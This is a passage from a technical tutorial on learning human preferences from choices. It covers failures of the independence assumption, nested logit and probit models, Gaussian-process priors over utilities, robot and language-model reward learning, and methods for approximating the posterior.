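With equal numbers of committed dog lovers and cat lovers, the model gives the right shares for "dog", "cat" and "feline". It also describes the simulated annotators in the Oppenheimer experiment well. However, estimation is harder, because the log-likelihood is no longer concave and the learner has to find the types as well as their utilities. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) reports that, with two equally common types, about 6n queries on sets of two and three are enough for n alternatives. Each query in that count returns the choice probabilities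 for a set, which in practice take many answers to estimate.

*Nested logit* puts similar alternatives into groups. The group's weight in the softmax formula is

(Σ exp(f(xⱼ)/(λμ)))^μ

where the sum runs over the group's members and μ lies between 0 and 1. With μ = 1 this is ordinary softmax. As μ approaches zero, the group counts as much as its best member alone. In the bus example, the car's probability is 1/(1 + 2^μ), which is 0.33 for μ = 1, 0.41 for μ = 0.5 and close to 0.5 for a very small μ. The model is cheap to compute, but somebody has to decide the groups in advance. This is easy for buses and much harder for a stream of new images or texts, which may be alike in one respect and different in another.

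A probit model can express similarity without fixed groups, by allowing the disturbances of similar alternatives to be correlated. If "dog", "cat" and "feline" have equal utilities and equal noise, and the disturbances of "cat" and "feline" have correlation r, then the probability of choosing "dog" is

1/4 + arcsin((1 + r)/2)/(2π)

This gives 1/3 for r = 0, 0.45 for r = 0.9 and 1/2 for r = 1. Larger sets require the multidimensional integrals that made probit impractical for McFadden. They also require a correlation for every pair of alternatives, which the learner would have to estimate or derive from some measure of similarity.

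A person may also have several aims that conflict, such as price and quality. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes models with several latent utilities. In such models, a person can keep every alternative that no other alternative beats on all the utilities, so the learner doesn't have to score a cheap car and a good car on one scale. But the learner must infer several functions from the same few answers. Benavoli and Azzimonti warn that the computation for choice data can grow factorially with the size of the choice set, depending on the problem and on what people choose. The learner also has no single number to maximise, and someone still has to decide how to trade off the aims.

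None of these models readily explains the attraction effect. Correlated noise and mixed tastes both imply that a decoy takes choices mainly from the alternative it resembles, but the students picked that alternative more often when the decoy was available.

The simplest response is to keep the softmax likelihood and leave near-duplicates out of the choice sets. This adds no computation, but a filter that compares wording would not have been enough in the Oppenheimer experiment, because GPT-4's three answers could differ in wording and still appeal to the same annotators for the same reason. Two alternatives are near-duplicates in this sense if people tend to like or dislike them together, which may not be known until choices have been collected. When the sources of the alternatives are known, it is safer to balance them, with two answers from each model instead of one from one model and three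 from the other. Some pairs can also be shown both alone and within larger sets. If the odds between the two alternatives differ by more than chance would explain, IIA has failed for them.

### What pairs hide about a divided group

Pairwise data often appear to fit a single utility function because they can't show that people disagree. If a group splits 50–50 between two responses, each person may be wavering, half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or everyone may be indifferent but forced by the interface to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that a learner can't distinguish these cases from anonymous pairwise choices, however many it collects. Each case calls for a different remedy, such as averaging out the wavering, building separate models for the two camps, or asking the indifferent people a better question.

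Saravanan and colleagues show that two changes to the questions are enough to tell the cases apart. The first is to ask each person the same question twice. In a firmly divided group, two different people disagree half the time, but each person gives the same answer both times, whereas people who waver contradict themselves as often as they contradict others. The second change is to allow "can't tell" as an answer, which identifies people who are indifferent. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this only on synthetic data, and the method assumes that people don't remember their first answer when asked again.

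Pairwise choices also can't determine a group's average utility. If one person's utility gap between two responses is 5λ and another's is −5λ, the average gap is zero and each response wins half the time. If the first person's gap were 10λ, the average would be 2.5λ, but that person's preferred response would still win only 50.3% of the time. Procaccia and colleagues prove that for some groups of two people, any method's error in the average utilities can be arbitrarily large, even with unlimited comparisons. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), even a little information about which annotators gave which answers can improve training considerably.

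Offering a third alternative can reveal disagreement among people that doesn't show up in pairwise choices. Suppose half of a newspaper's readers give a left-wing, a neutral and a right-wing article utilities of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. At λ = 1, the readers as a whole split exactly 50–50 between any two articles, just as they would if they were all indifferent. When they choose among all three, the neutral article gets only 12% of the choices and the others get 44% each, whereas indifferent readers would give each a third.

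Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use this kind of symmetry to prove that one pairwise answer per person can't identify how tastes are distributed, even with infinitely many people. They also restate a result from econometrics showing that one choice among three alternatives per person is enough, provided that utilities are linear in known features, the alternatives vary enough and there are infinitely many people. Their training method groups annotators by taste. It alternates between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each type and training a language model for each type with these probabilities as weights.

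A learner that fitted a single softmax model to the newspaper's three-way data would still infer the wrong utilities. It would place the neutral article's utility about 1.3λ below those of the other two, although the neutral article ties with each of them in a direct comparison. This error comes from the same failure of IIA from which another learner can infer that the readers disagree.

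## A Gaussian-process prior over the utility function

A person who answers 30 questions with four images each sees at most 120 images, while an image generator can produce millions. If the utilities of different images were unrelated, the answers would give the learner no information about the images that never appeared. Even among the 120, most would appear only once, too rarely for a reliable estimate. The learner therefore needs an assumption that links the utilities of different alternatives, usually that similar alternatives have similar utilities.

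A *Gaussian process* turns this assumption into a prior over utility functions. Each alternative x is a list of features, such as a robot's speed and direction. For any finite set of alternatives, the process gives their utilities a joint Gaussian distribution. Two functions specify it completely. The mean function gives the expected utility of each alternative, and most learners set it to zero, so that no alternative is a favourite before the first answer. The *kernel* k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the utilities of x and x′. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

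k(x, x′) = s² exp(−Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / (2ℓᵢ²))

The sum runs over the features. The *length scale* ℓᵢ determines how far feature i has to change before utility can change much. If two alternatives differ in only one feature, the correlation between their utilities is 0.61 when they are one length scale apart, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. A short length scale describes someone whose utility can change sharply between similar alternatives, while a very long one means that the feature hardly affects utility.

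The variance s² describes how widely utilities spread. Only the size of s relative to the noise level λ matters, and a large s relative to λ describes someone with decisive preferences. The utility gap between two dissimilar alternatives has a standard deviation of about 1.4s. With a gap of that size, the person picks the better alternative 80% of the time if s = λ and 99% of the time if s = 3λ.

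### From seen alternatives to unseen ones

Suppose for a moment that the learner knew the utilities f of n alternatives and wanted to predict the utility of a new one, x\*. Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between the known alternatives, and k\* the column of kernel values between each of them and x\*. The utility of x\* then has a Gaussian distribution with

mean = k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ f

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ k\*

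The mean is a weighted sum of the known utilities, in which alternatives similar to the new one usually count for more. The matrix K⁻¹ prevents two nearly identical alternatives from counting as two separate pieces of evidence. The variance is the prior variance minus the part explained by the known utilities.

Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate the method with a person's preferred home temperature. Suppose s = 1, the length scale is 3 °C, and the utility of 20 °C is known to be 1. The predicted utility is then 0.95 at 21 °C (standard deviation 0.32), 0.61 at 23 °C (standard deviation 0.80), and 0.14 at 26 °C (standard deviation 0.99). Far from 20 °C, the prediction returns to the prior.

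### How a choice changes the prior

The learner observes choices, not utilities. Suppose a person can choose among 12, 16, 20 and 24 °C. Before the learner observes a choice, the four utilities have a joint Gaussian prior with mean zero. The utilities of neighbouring temperatures have a correlation of 0.41, and those of temperatures further apart are almost independent.

If the person picks 20 °C, the learner multiplies the prior density of every possible set of four utilities by the softmax probability of that pick. At λ = 1, utilities of −0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5 give the pick a probability of 0.455, while utilities of 0.5, 1, 0 and −0.5 give it 0.167. The pick therefore multiplies the ratio of the first set's density to the second's by 2.7.

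For a series of questions, f lists the utilities of all the distinct alternatives that appeared. With Cₘ for the choice set in question m and yₘ for the pick, the posterior is

p(f | choices) ∝ exp(−½ fᵀ K⁻¹ f) × ∏ₘ [ exp(f(yₘ)/λ) / Σ_{x in Cₘ} exp(f(x)/λ) ]

The first factor is the Gaussian prior and the second is the softmax likelihood. Astudillo and colleagues use this combination in their experiments. The product isn't Gaussian, and the constant that makes it integrate to one has no simple formula, so learners have to approximate the posterior.

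The most probable utilities do have a simple structure. At the peak of the posterior, the pull of the prior exactly balances the gradient of the log-likelihood, which gives

f(x) = Σⱼ k(x, xⱼ) gⱼ

where gⱼ is the gradient for alternative xⱼ: the observed pick minus the predicted probability, divided by λ and added up over the questions. The formula also holds for alternatives that the person never saw. Each win raises the utility of everything similar to the winner, and each loss lowers the utility of everything similar to the loser.

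In the temperature example, the values of g are −0.18, −0.22, 0.64 and −0.24, and the most probable utilities are −0.25, −0.04, 0.45 and 0.02. Although 24 °C lost, its utility is slightly above zero because it is close to the winner. The 16 °C option is just as close to the winner, but it is also next to another loser, which lowers its utility to −0.04. The most probable utility of 21 °C, which wasn't on offer, is 0.40.

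Benavoli and Azzimonti tested such predictions with simulated, error-free answers from a person whose utility had three peaks between 10 and 25 °C. After 19 comparisons, none involving 18 °C, the learner could not predict whether this person preferred 20 °C to 18 °C. After 40, it predicted with near certainty that they preferred 20 °C, although the data still didn't include that pair. Benavoli and Azzimonti fixed the length scale at 1.5 °C here. A learner can instead choose the length scales and noise level that make the observed choices most probable on average over the prior, but several settings may fit a few answers almost equally well.

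The kernel doesn't solve the red-bus problem of near-duplicate alternatives. It correlates the learner's beliefs about utilities, whereas the problem comes from correlated disturbances at the moment of choice. If two buses have identical features, the prior makes their utilities equal, but softmax still overstates their combined share of the choices.

### A utility for each alternative or a score for each pair

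The first Gaussian-process model of this kind used pairs. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, put the process on the utility of each item and used a probit likelihood for each comparison. They predict that item r beats item s with probability

Φ((μᵣ − μₛ) / √(2σ² + v))

where μᵣ and μₛ are the estimated utilities, σ is the noise on each item, and v is the learner's remaining variance for the gap between the two utilities. Suppose the estimated gap is 1 and 2σ² = 1. If the learner is sure of the gap, the predicted probability is 84%. If v = 3, it is only 69%. The error bars therefore make predictions more cautious where the learner has little evidence.

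González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, place the Gaussian-process prior on a function of pairs instead of on a utility function over single alternatives. Their function takes both alternatives as input and returns a score, which a logistic curve turns into the probability that the first beats the second. If each alternative has d features, the function has 2d inputs. To find the best alternative, they average each one's predicted probability of winning over many opponents and choose the one with the highest average. In their experiments, the method needed far fewer comparisons than existing methods, which they attribute largely to how it models correlations between pairs.

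Only Chu and Ghahramani's design extends directly to larger choice sets. The learner keeps the same process over utilities and replaces the pairwise likelihood with softmax, as Rajagopalan and colleagues do for generated images. A function of pairs doesn't determine the probability of a pick among four alternatives. A learner that uses one would have to split the pick into pairs, which involves double counting, or model a function of all four alternatives together, with 4d inputs.

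The pairwise design can represent cyclic preferences. Suppose a person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. No utilities can produce this pattern, and the best-fitting utility model makes all three equal and predicts 50% for every pair. A function of pairs can match all three probabilities, but then there is no best alternative, since each of the three wins equally often.

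Whether a function of pairs allows cycles depends on its kernel. If the score is the utility gap f(x) − f(x′), and f has kernel k, the covariance between the scores of the pairs (x, x′) and (u, u′) is

k(x, u) − k(x, u′) − k(x′, u) + k(x′, u′)

Benavoli and Azzimonti call this the *preference kernel*. A pairwise model with this kernel is Chu and Ghahramani's utility model in another form, so it rules out cycles without needing extra data. Other kernels allow cycles, so the model has to learn from the answers that most people's preferences are fairly consistent. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that this takes a lot of data.

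The two models also differ in computing time. Exact calculations with a Gaussian process take time proportional to the cube of the number of rows in its covariance matrix. The utility model has one row for each distinct alternative, and the pairwise model has one for each distinct pair. If a person compares all 45 pairs of ten items, the matrices have 10 and 45 rows, so the pairwise model takes about 90 times as long. If every comparison involves two new items, however, the utility model has the larger matrix.

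### Learning a robot's reward function

A robot that plans its own movements needs a reward for each possible trajectory, so a model that predicts only which of two trajectories a person would prefer is inconvenient. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) therefore put a Gaussian-process prior on the reward itself. They describe each trajectory by a few features, and a person compares two trajectories at a time. A probit likelihood models the person's choices, and the learner selects each comparison to gain as much information as possible about the reward.

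Comparisons can't determine the level of the reward, so the researchers set it to zero at one arbitrary point and adjust the kernel to match. They argue that this adds no assumption, since any reward function can be shifted to pass through zero there. The shift doesn't restrict the preferences the function can represent, but the resulting prior is not quite neutral about the choice of point. With s = 1, the reward gap between the fixed point and a distant trajectory has a prior variance of 1, while the gap between two trajectories far from it and from each other has a prior variance of 2.

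Earlier methods for choosing informative questions mostly assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features. Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this assumption with mini-golf, in which a robot arm controls only the speed and angle of its shot. A reward that is linear in speed and angle can rank hard shots above soft ones, or left above right, but its highest value always lies at an extreme of both, so a medium-speed shot down the middle can't be the best one. Adding the distance to each target as a feature would solve this, but somebody would have to know where the targets are.

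Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, report the full set of experiments. They first simulated people's answers in three environments:

- **Driver**, in which a car reacts to another car cutting in, with four features such as speed and distance to the other car.
- **Tosser**, in which a robot knocks a falling capsule towards baskets, with two features.
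- **Swimmer**, in which a three-link robot moves across a plane, with ten features taken from its raw states and actions.

The simulated people had either a linear or a quadratic reward and answered up to 200 questions with normally distributed noise. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted choices better than the linear model in all three environments. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, as expected, but the Gaussian process caught up in Driver and Tosser. In Swimmer, the Gaussian process was still behind after 200 questions, though improving.

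Bıyık and colleagues attribute the Swimmer result to the number of features. By a rough calculation, if features vary independently with a standard deviation of one length scale, two trajectories at a typical distance have a correlation of about 0.14 with two features and 0.00005 with ten. With ten features, each answer therefore gives almost no information about most other trajectories. Longer length scales would help, but would mean assuming a smoother reward.

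Questions chosen to be informative also worked better than random ones, though the size of the advantage depended on the test set. In most randomly generated trajectories, the car hardly moved or the robot missed the capsule, so the researchers selected a varied set for testing. They note that a test set dominated by such uninteresting trajectories could have made random questions look just as good.

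In the mini-golf study, ten people taught a real robot. Each person gave the eight targets different scores from 2 to 9, which were hidden from the robot, and then answered 50 comparisons. Three methods each learned from a separate set of 15 comparisons, and the remaining five were used for testing. The robot then showed each person the best shot according to each method, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

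| Reward model | Questions | Test accuracy | Average rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Informative | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear | Informative | 62% | 3.4 |

The first method did significantly better than the other two on both measures. It correctly predicted 37 of the test answers, and each of the others predicted 31, but there were only 50 answers in the test. The ratings are more informative, since they show whether the robot had learned to do what the person wanted. Of the two less accurate methods, the linear model received lower ratings for its shots because it could rarely aim at a target in the middle. The game had only two features and a reward that a linear function of them couldn't express, which suited the Gaussian process.

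Sometimes a robot only has to find the best trajectory, not learn the reward of every other one. For this case, the 2023 paper tests a variant in which one of the two trajectories in each question is always the current best guess. In Driver and Swimmer simulations with rewards drawn from the prior, the variant found good trajectories with fewer questions than the original method. With more questions, the original method overtook it in Driver, probably because the variant had neglected regions where it underestimated the reward. The variant took about 0.12 seconds to choose a question from a set of 1,000 trajectories, while the original took over 80 seconds because it evaluated every possible pair.

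### Linear, neural and Gaussian-process rewards

A linear reward has one weight for each feature, so it needs few answers and little computation. A prior on the weights gives it error bars, and if that prior is Gaussian, the reward is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. But someone has to choose features in which the reward is close to linear.

A neural network learns its own features. The usual reward model for text, as *ToolRM* (2025) describes it, starts from a trained language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the whole network to fit pairwise comparisons. According to Bıyık and colleagues, neural rewards for robots typically need tens of thousands of comparisons. Starting from a language model helps. Ziegler and colleagues succeeded with 5,000 four-way choices, but that is still far more than one person will answer.

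An ordinary neural reward model gives no error bars. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) adds a second output, so that the network gives a mean and a standard deviation for each response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* also learns both. For texts unlike the training data, the variance of a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel returns to its prior value, but nothing in the formulas of these two models makes their standard deviations grow. Both models also compute the variance of the gap in utility between two responses by adding the responses' variances, which treats the errors as independent. If two nearly identical responses each have a standard deviation of 1 and their utilities have a correlation of 0.95, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.32, but adding the variances gives 1.41.

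However, a Gaussian process predicts well only if its kernel suits the utility function. If the length scale is too long, the model will give too little uncertainty to the utilities of alternatives for which it has little data.

Neural networks also handle large datasets much more easily than Gaussian processes do. The 60,000 four-way choices that Ziegler and colleagues collected for one summarization model could involve 240,000 different texts. An exact Gaussian process would need a matrix with 58 billion entries, which would take up about 460 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe approximations that summarize the function with a smaller set of reference points, so computing time grows only in proportion to the amount of data. They use one for a large dataset of film preferences.

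A Gaussian process still needs good features, even with approximations of this kind. Rajagopalan and colleagues define theirs over a small number of settings that alter an image generator's internal features, because using the image's pixels would give far too many dimensions. They typically allow about 50 questions per person.

### Matching people with language models

In *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, the alternatives are language models, and a person compares two models' responses to the same prompt. The kernel measures how similar the models' capabilities are, so a preference for one model also raises the estimated utility of similar models. The paper extends the usual utility function to depend on hidden objectives, such as low cost or detailed answers, and updates an estimate of which objectives the person cares about. People can also add comments such as "I need a cheap model", which affect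 the choice of models to compare.

The researchers tested the system on 25 OpenAI models and 20 simulated users, each with between five and nine objectives. CUPID found a best-matching model for every user, in an average of 1 to 2.4 rounds across the four test settings. Without the comments, it still succeeded for every user, in an average of 1.6 to 4.2 rounds. A Bradley-Terry method modelled on a public chatbot arena succeeded for between 20% and 100% of users, depending on the setting. The test was favourable to CUPID because the simulated user was a language model that judged from a table of the models' properties, and CUPID had the same kind of information.

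In a blinded study, 51 people compared the models that CUPID and the arena-style method had selected for them. CUPID's choices cost less, and people rated their quality as similar or better. Its advantage was larger when people had only a vague idea of what they wanted. But CUPID also differed from the arena-style method in its comments, its limits on cost and its way of choosing questions, so the study doesn't show how much the Gaussian process contributed.

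Computing time isn't a problem with so few alternatives. With 125 models, CUPID's own calculations took 0.7 seconds, not counting the time to interpret comments, and waiting for the language models took much longer. But the kernel compares models, not the text they write. If a person prefers one answer because it is short and clear, CUPID can't connect that preference to another short, clear answer. For future work, the paper proposes a kernel based on *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent texts. CUPID could then use a few choices to estimate the utility of texts that nobody has compared, but only if distances between embeddings reflect the differences that matter to the person.

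## Approximating the posterior

After 30 questions with four new images each, the posterior is a joint distribution over 120 utilities. Multiplying the prior by the softmax likelihood gives the posterior only up to the constant that makes it integrate to one. To get an estimate with error bars, the learner has to average over this joint distribution.

The softmax log-likelihood contains the logarithm of a sum of exponentials for every question, and the integral that normalizes the posterior has no closed form. Approximating it on a grid with ten values for each of the 120 utilities would take 10¹²⁰ points. If people instead reported their utilities with normally distributed errors, every term in the log posterior would be quadratic, so the posterior would be Gaussian with a known mean and covariance.

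The posterior isn't symmetric. Suppose a person picks one of two images. The likelihood is close to one whenever the winner's utility is far above the loser's, so only the prior limits how large the gap can be. A large gap the other way has a likelihood close to zero. The posterior for the gap therefore has a longer tail toward higher utility for the winner, which a Gaussian approximation can't reproduce.

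### Laplace's method

Laplace's method finds the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature there. The log-likelihood is concave and the Gaussian prior adds more downward curvature, so there is only one peak. The learner can find it with Newton's method, which treats the log posterior as quadratic at the current guess and jumps to the top of that quadratic:

new f = f + (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹ (g − K⁻¹f)

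Here g is the gradient of the log-likelihood, and W is minus the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood. At the peak, the step is zero, and (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹ is the covariance of the approximation.

Suppose a person picks A from three unrelated images, each utility has a standard normal prior, and λ = 1. K is then the identity matrix. Starting from zero utilities, softmax gives each image a probability of 1/3, so the gradient is 2/3 for A and −1/3 for each of the other two. In this direction, the prior contributes a curvature of 1 and the likelihood 1/3. Dividing the gradient by the total curvature of 4/3 gives utilities of 0.5, −0.25 and −0.25. At these values, the gradient for A is 0.486 from the likelihood and −0.5 from the prior. A second step moves the utilities to 0.490, −0.245 and −0.245, and further steps hardly change them.

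The curvature gives standard deviations of 0.90 for A and 0.93 for each loser, so after one click the posterior is only slightly narrower than the prior. If the utility of a fourth image outside the choice set has a correlation of 0.6 with A's and none with the losers', its estimated utility is 0.6 × 0.490, or 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.97.

With only three utilities, a computer can also integrate the posterior numerically. The exact means are 0.52 for A, −0.26 for each loser, and 0.31 for the fourth image, and A's standard deviation is 0.92. Laplace's method slightly underestimates all of these because the peak of a skewed distribution isn't at its mean.

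The error in Laplace's method is larger for people with decisive preferences. Suppose a person picks one of two unrelated images, and the prior standard deviation s of each utility is 3λ. The posterior for the gap between their utilities peaks at 2.05λ, but its mean is 3.12λ. Laplace's method gives a 21% probability that the rejected image has the higher utility, but the exact figure is 12%.

*Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) shows a similar error in the related problem of binary classification. Laplace's approximation had its peak in the right place but put too much probability on one side of the peak.

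### Variational inference

Variational inference also fits a Gaussian, but chooses its mean m and covariance S to match the posterior as a whole. It does this by maximising

bound = E_q[ℓ(f)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

where q is the Gaussian, ℓ is the log-likelihood, and E_q is an average over q. The KL divergence measures how far q is from the prior. The bound rewards a Gaussian that explains the choices and penalises one that departs from the prior without good reason. It can never exceed the logarithm of the overall probability of the choices, and the difference is exactly KL(q ‖ posterior). Raising the bound therefore brings q closer to the posterior, even though the learner can't calculate the distance between them.

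The best Gaussian satisfies two conditions:

m = K E_q[g]

S⁻¹ = K⁻¹ + E_q[W]

These are the equations of Laplace's method, with the gradient and curvature averaged over the whole Gaussian instead of taken at the peak. In the example with s = 3λ, averaging changes the estimated gap from 2.05λ to 3.09λ.

For a softmax choice, the expected log-likelihood is the mean utility of the chosen alternative, divided by λ, minus the average log of a sum of exponentials. This average has no closed form, so a program estimates it with random draws. It writes S as LLᵀ, draws a vector z of independent standard normal numbers, and calculates the log-likelihood at m + Lz. It can differentiate the result with respect to m and L, so it can find a good fit by gradient ascent. Erarslan and colleagues also use random draws to estimate the expected log-likelihood in their pairwise model with "can't tell" answers.

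The typical error is a Gaussian that is too narrow, because KL(q ‖ posterior) heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has almost none but only lightly penalises missing part of a tail. The fit can become much worse if the program also forces S to be diagonal to save time, because each choice compares alternatives and so makes their utilities depend on each other in the posterior. Benavoli and Azzimonti warn against a diagonal covariance for this reason in their Gaussian-process version of the Plackett-Luce model.

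For large datasets, the learner can use the reference points mentioned earlier, called *inducing points*. It fits q only to the utilities at these points and computes the others with the usual Gaussian-process prediction formulas. Suppose 1,000 questions with four alternatives each involve 4,000 utilities. An exact calculation takes on the order of 4,000³, or 64 billion, operations. Using 200 inducing points reduces this to 4,000 × 200², or 160 million. The learner can also use a random sample of the questions at each step. The approximation is less accurate if the inducing points are too far apart to capture how the utility varies between them.

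The bound also helps choose the kernel's length scales. Computing the average probability of the observed choices under the prior requires the same intractable integral, so Erarslan and colleagues maximise the bound instead, adjusting the length scales and the just-noticeable difference together with q. Laplace's method gives its own estimate of the average probability, which is 0.326 in the three-image example. The exact value is 1/3 by symmetry.

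### Expectation propagation

Expectation propagation replaces the likelihood of each question with a Gaussian factor. The product of these factors and the prior is Gaussian, so predictions are easy. To choose the factors, the learner goes through the questions repeatedly and does the following for each:

1. It removes the question's factor from the current approximation.
2. It multiplies what remains by the exact likelihood of the answer.
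3. It calculates the mean and covariance of the result.
4. It chooses a new factor that gives the approximation the same mean and covariance.

The likelihood of a pairwise choice depends only on the difference between the two utilities, so step 3 requires a one-dimensional integral. With q alternatives, the integral has q − 1 dimensions. Siivola and colleagues therefore estimate the mean and covariance by sampling, which adds random error to every update. They also keep the alternatives in each choice set at least a minimum distance apart to make the method more robust.

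The method gives the exact mean and covariance when there is a single question, but only an approximation when there are several, because each update relies on Gaussian factors for the other questions. In the classification example in *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification*, it covered the skewed posterior better than Laplace's method did.

The table compares the methods for one choice between two unrelated images with s = 3λ. Gaps are in units of λ.

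| Method | Mean gap | Standard deviation | Probability that the loser is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.12 | 2.87 | 12% |
| Laplace | 2.05 | 2.53 | 21% |
| Variational inference | 3.09 | 2.74 | 13% |
| Expectation propagation | 3.12 | 2.87 | 14% |

Even when expectation propagation gets the mean and standard deviation right, it slightly overestimates the probability that the losing alternative is better, because it replaces a skewed posterior with a symmetric one.

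### Drawing utilities at random

The learner can also represent the posterior by a large collection of possible utilities. The simplest way is to draw utilities from the prior and weight each draw by the probability it gives to the observed choices. For the click on A among three images, four draws might look like this:

| Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Probability of picking A | Share of total weight |
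|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.516 | 38% |
| −0.4 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 0.159 | 12% |
| 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0.515 | 38% |
| −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.155 | 12% |

The plain average of A's utility is zero, and the weighted average is 0.32. With enough draws, the weighted average would approach the exact value of 0.52. This method, *importance weighting*, doesn't use a Gaussian approximation and takes only a few lines of code.

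Weighting draws from the prior becomes unreliable as the number of questions grows, because few draws fit all the answers well. In this example, a large set of weighted draws is about as informative as an unweighted set 69% as large. After 30 such questions, each about three new and unrelated images, 100,000 weighted draws would be less informative than two unweighted ones.

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) avoids wasting draws in this way. It builds a chain of draws by changing each one to produce the next, using a rule that makes the chain visit every region in proportion to its posterior probability. Consecutive draws are similar, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 independent draws would. The early draws also depend on the starting point, so people usually discard them and run several chains to check that the chains agree.

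*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* treats the utilities as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape whose valleys are the regions of high posterior probability. It gives the ball a random push, uses the landscape's gradient to simulate its path for a while, and proposes the end point as the next draw. An accept-or-reject step corrects for errors in the simulation. Guided by the gradient, the ball can travel far without ending up in an improbable region.

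*Elliptical slice sampling* suits Gaussian priors and needs no gradient. From the current utilities f, the program draws another set ν from the prior and considers the ellipse

f cos φ + ν sin φ

If f and ν are independent draws from the prior, every point on this ellipse is also a draw from the prior, because cos²φ + sin²φ = 1. The program therefore only has to check the likelihood. It multiplies the current likelihood by a random number between 0 and 1 and looks for a point on the ellipse whose likelihood exceeds that product.

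Suppose the current utilities of A, B and C are 0.5, −0.2 and −0.2, which give the click on A a probability of 0.502. Multiplying this by a random number, say 0.6, gives a threshold of 0.301. Suppose also that the draw from the prior is −0.4, 0.9 and 0.3. An angle of 60° gives utilities of −0.10, 0.68 and 0.16 and a likelihood of 0.224, which is below the threshold. The program then narrows the range of angles towards zero, where the ellipse passes through the current utilities, and tries 20°. This gives utilities of 0.33, 0.12 and −0.09 and a likelihood of 0.405, which is above the threshold, so this point becomes the next sample.

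Benavoli and Azzimonti use a faster version for answers without noise, where the only constraints are that certain utilities must be higher than others. The program can then calculate which parts of the ellipse satisfy these constraints, so it never rejects a point. They took 60,000 draws this way for the home-temperature example.

### From draws to predictions

To predict the answer to a new question, the learner needs the utilities of the alternatives in the new choice set, some of which may never have been shown to anyone. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a system that adapts an autonomous car's driving style to a person's preferences. For each posterior draw of the utilities of alternatives already shown, the learner uses the Gaussian-process formulas to draw the utilities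 of the new ones. It can draw the kernel's settings at the same time, so that the predictions also reflect uncertainty about the length scales. The learner then calculates the softmax probabilities for each draw and averages them over the draws.

The same method works for rankings. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated a person whose tastes changed with the seasons and who ranked a brownie, fruit cake and ice cream on 50 days of the year. They then estimated the probability of each of the six possible rankings on a new day by drawing the three utilities many times.

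Applying softmax once to the mean utilities is quicker, but it usually gives overconfident predictions. Suppose the estimated gap between two images is 3λ, which gives the better one a 95% chance of winning. If the gap is really 6λ, this chance rises by only 4.5 percentage points, but if the gap is really zero, it falls by 45. Averaging over both possibilities therefore gives a probability below 95%.

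In the example with s = 3λ, the mean gap of 3.12λ implies a 96% probability that the person would pick the same image again. Averaging the probability over the posterior gives 83%. In the three-image example, the two calculations give 52% and 48% for A.

For pairwise comparisons with a probit likelihood, Chu and Ghahramani's prediction formula averages over a Gaussian posterior. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* fits the posterior by Laplace's method and then uses this formula. The softmax likelihood has no such formula, so predictions usually require averaging over random draws, even when the approximate posterior is Gaussian.

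### Why the probit posterior has an exact form

With a probit likelihood, the posterior is a *skew Gaussian* distribution, which has extra parameters for its asymmetry. The probit probability that a person prefers x₁ to x₂ is the chance that the gap f(x₁) − f(x₂) plus some normal noise is positive, so learning that the person chose x₁ means learning that this noisy gap is positive. Before the choice is observed, the utilities and the noisy gap have a joint Gaussian distribution. Conditioning a joint Gaussian on some of its variables being positive gives a skew Gaussian distribution for the others.

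The same reasoning applies to every alternative, seen or unseen, so the posterior over the whole utility function is a *skew Gaussian process*. Choosing one of q alternatives adds q − 1 conditions, one for each rejected alternative, and the posterior is still a skew Gaussian process.

For one pair, the exact mean has a simple formula. If the gap has prior variance v and the noise on it has variance n, the posterior mean is

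√(2/π) · v/√(v + n)

In the example with s = 3λ, the utility gap has prior variance 18λ². If we replace the logistic noise behind softmax with normal noise of the same variance, n = 3.29λ², the posterior mean of the gap is 3.11λ, almost the same as the 3.12λ from softmax.

The argument fails for softmax because the difference between two Gumbel disturbances has a logistic distribution. The utilities and the noisy gap between them are then not jointly Gaussian, so conditioning on a positive gap doesn't produce a skew Gaussian.

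To draw from the exact posterior, the program first draws the noisy gaps from a Gaussian restricted to positive values, for example with the version of elliptical slice sampling that never rejects. It then obtains the utilities from an ordinary Gaussian. The posterior's normalizing constant is still a high-dimensional normal probability, which is hard to compute, so Benavoli and Azzimonti use Laplace's method to choose the length scales even when they draw the utilities from the exact posterior.

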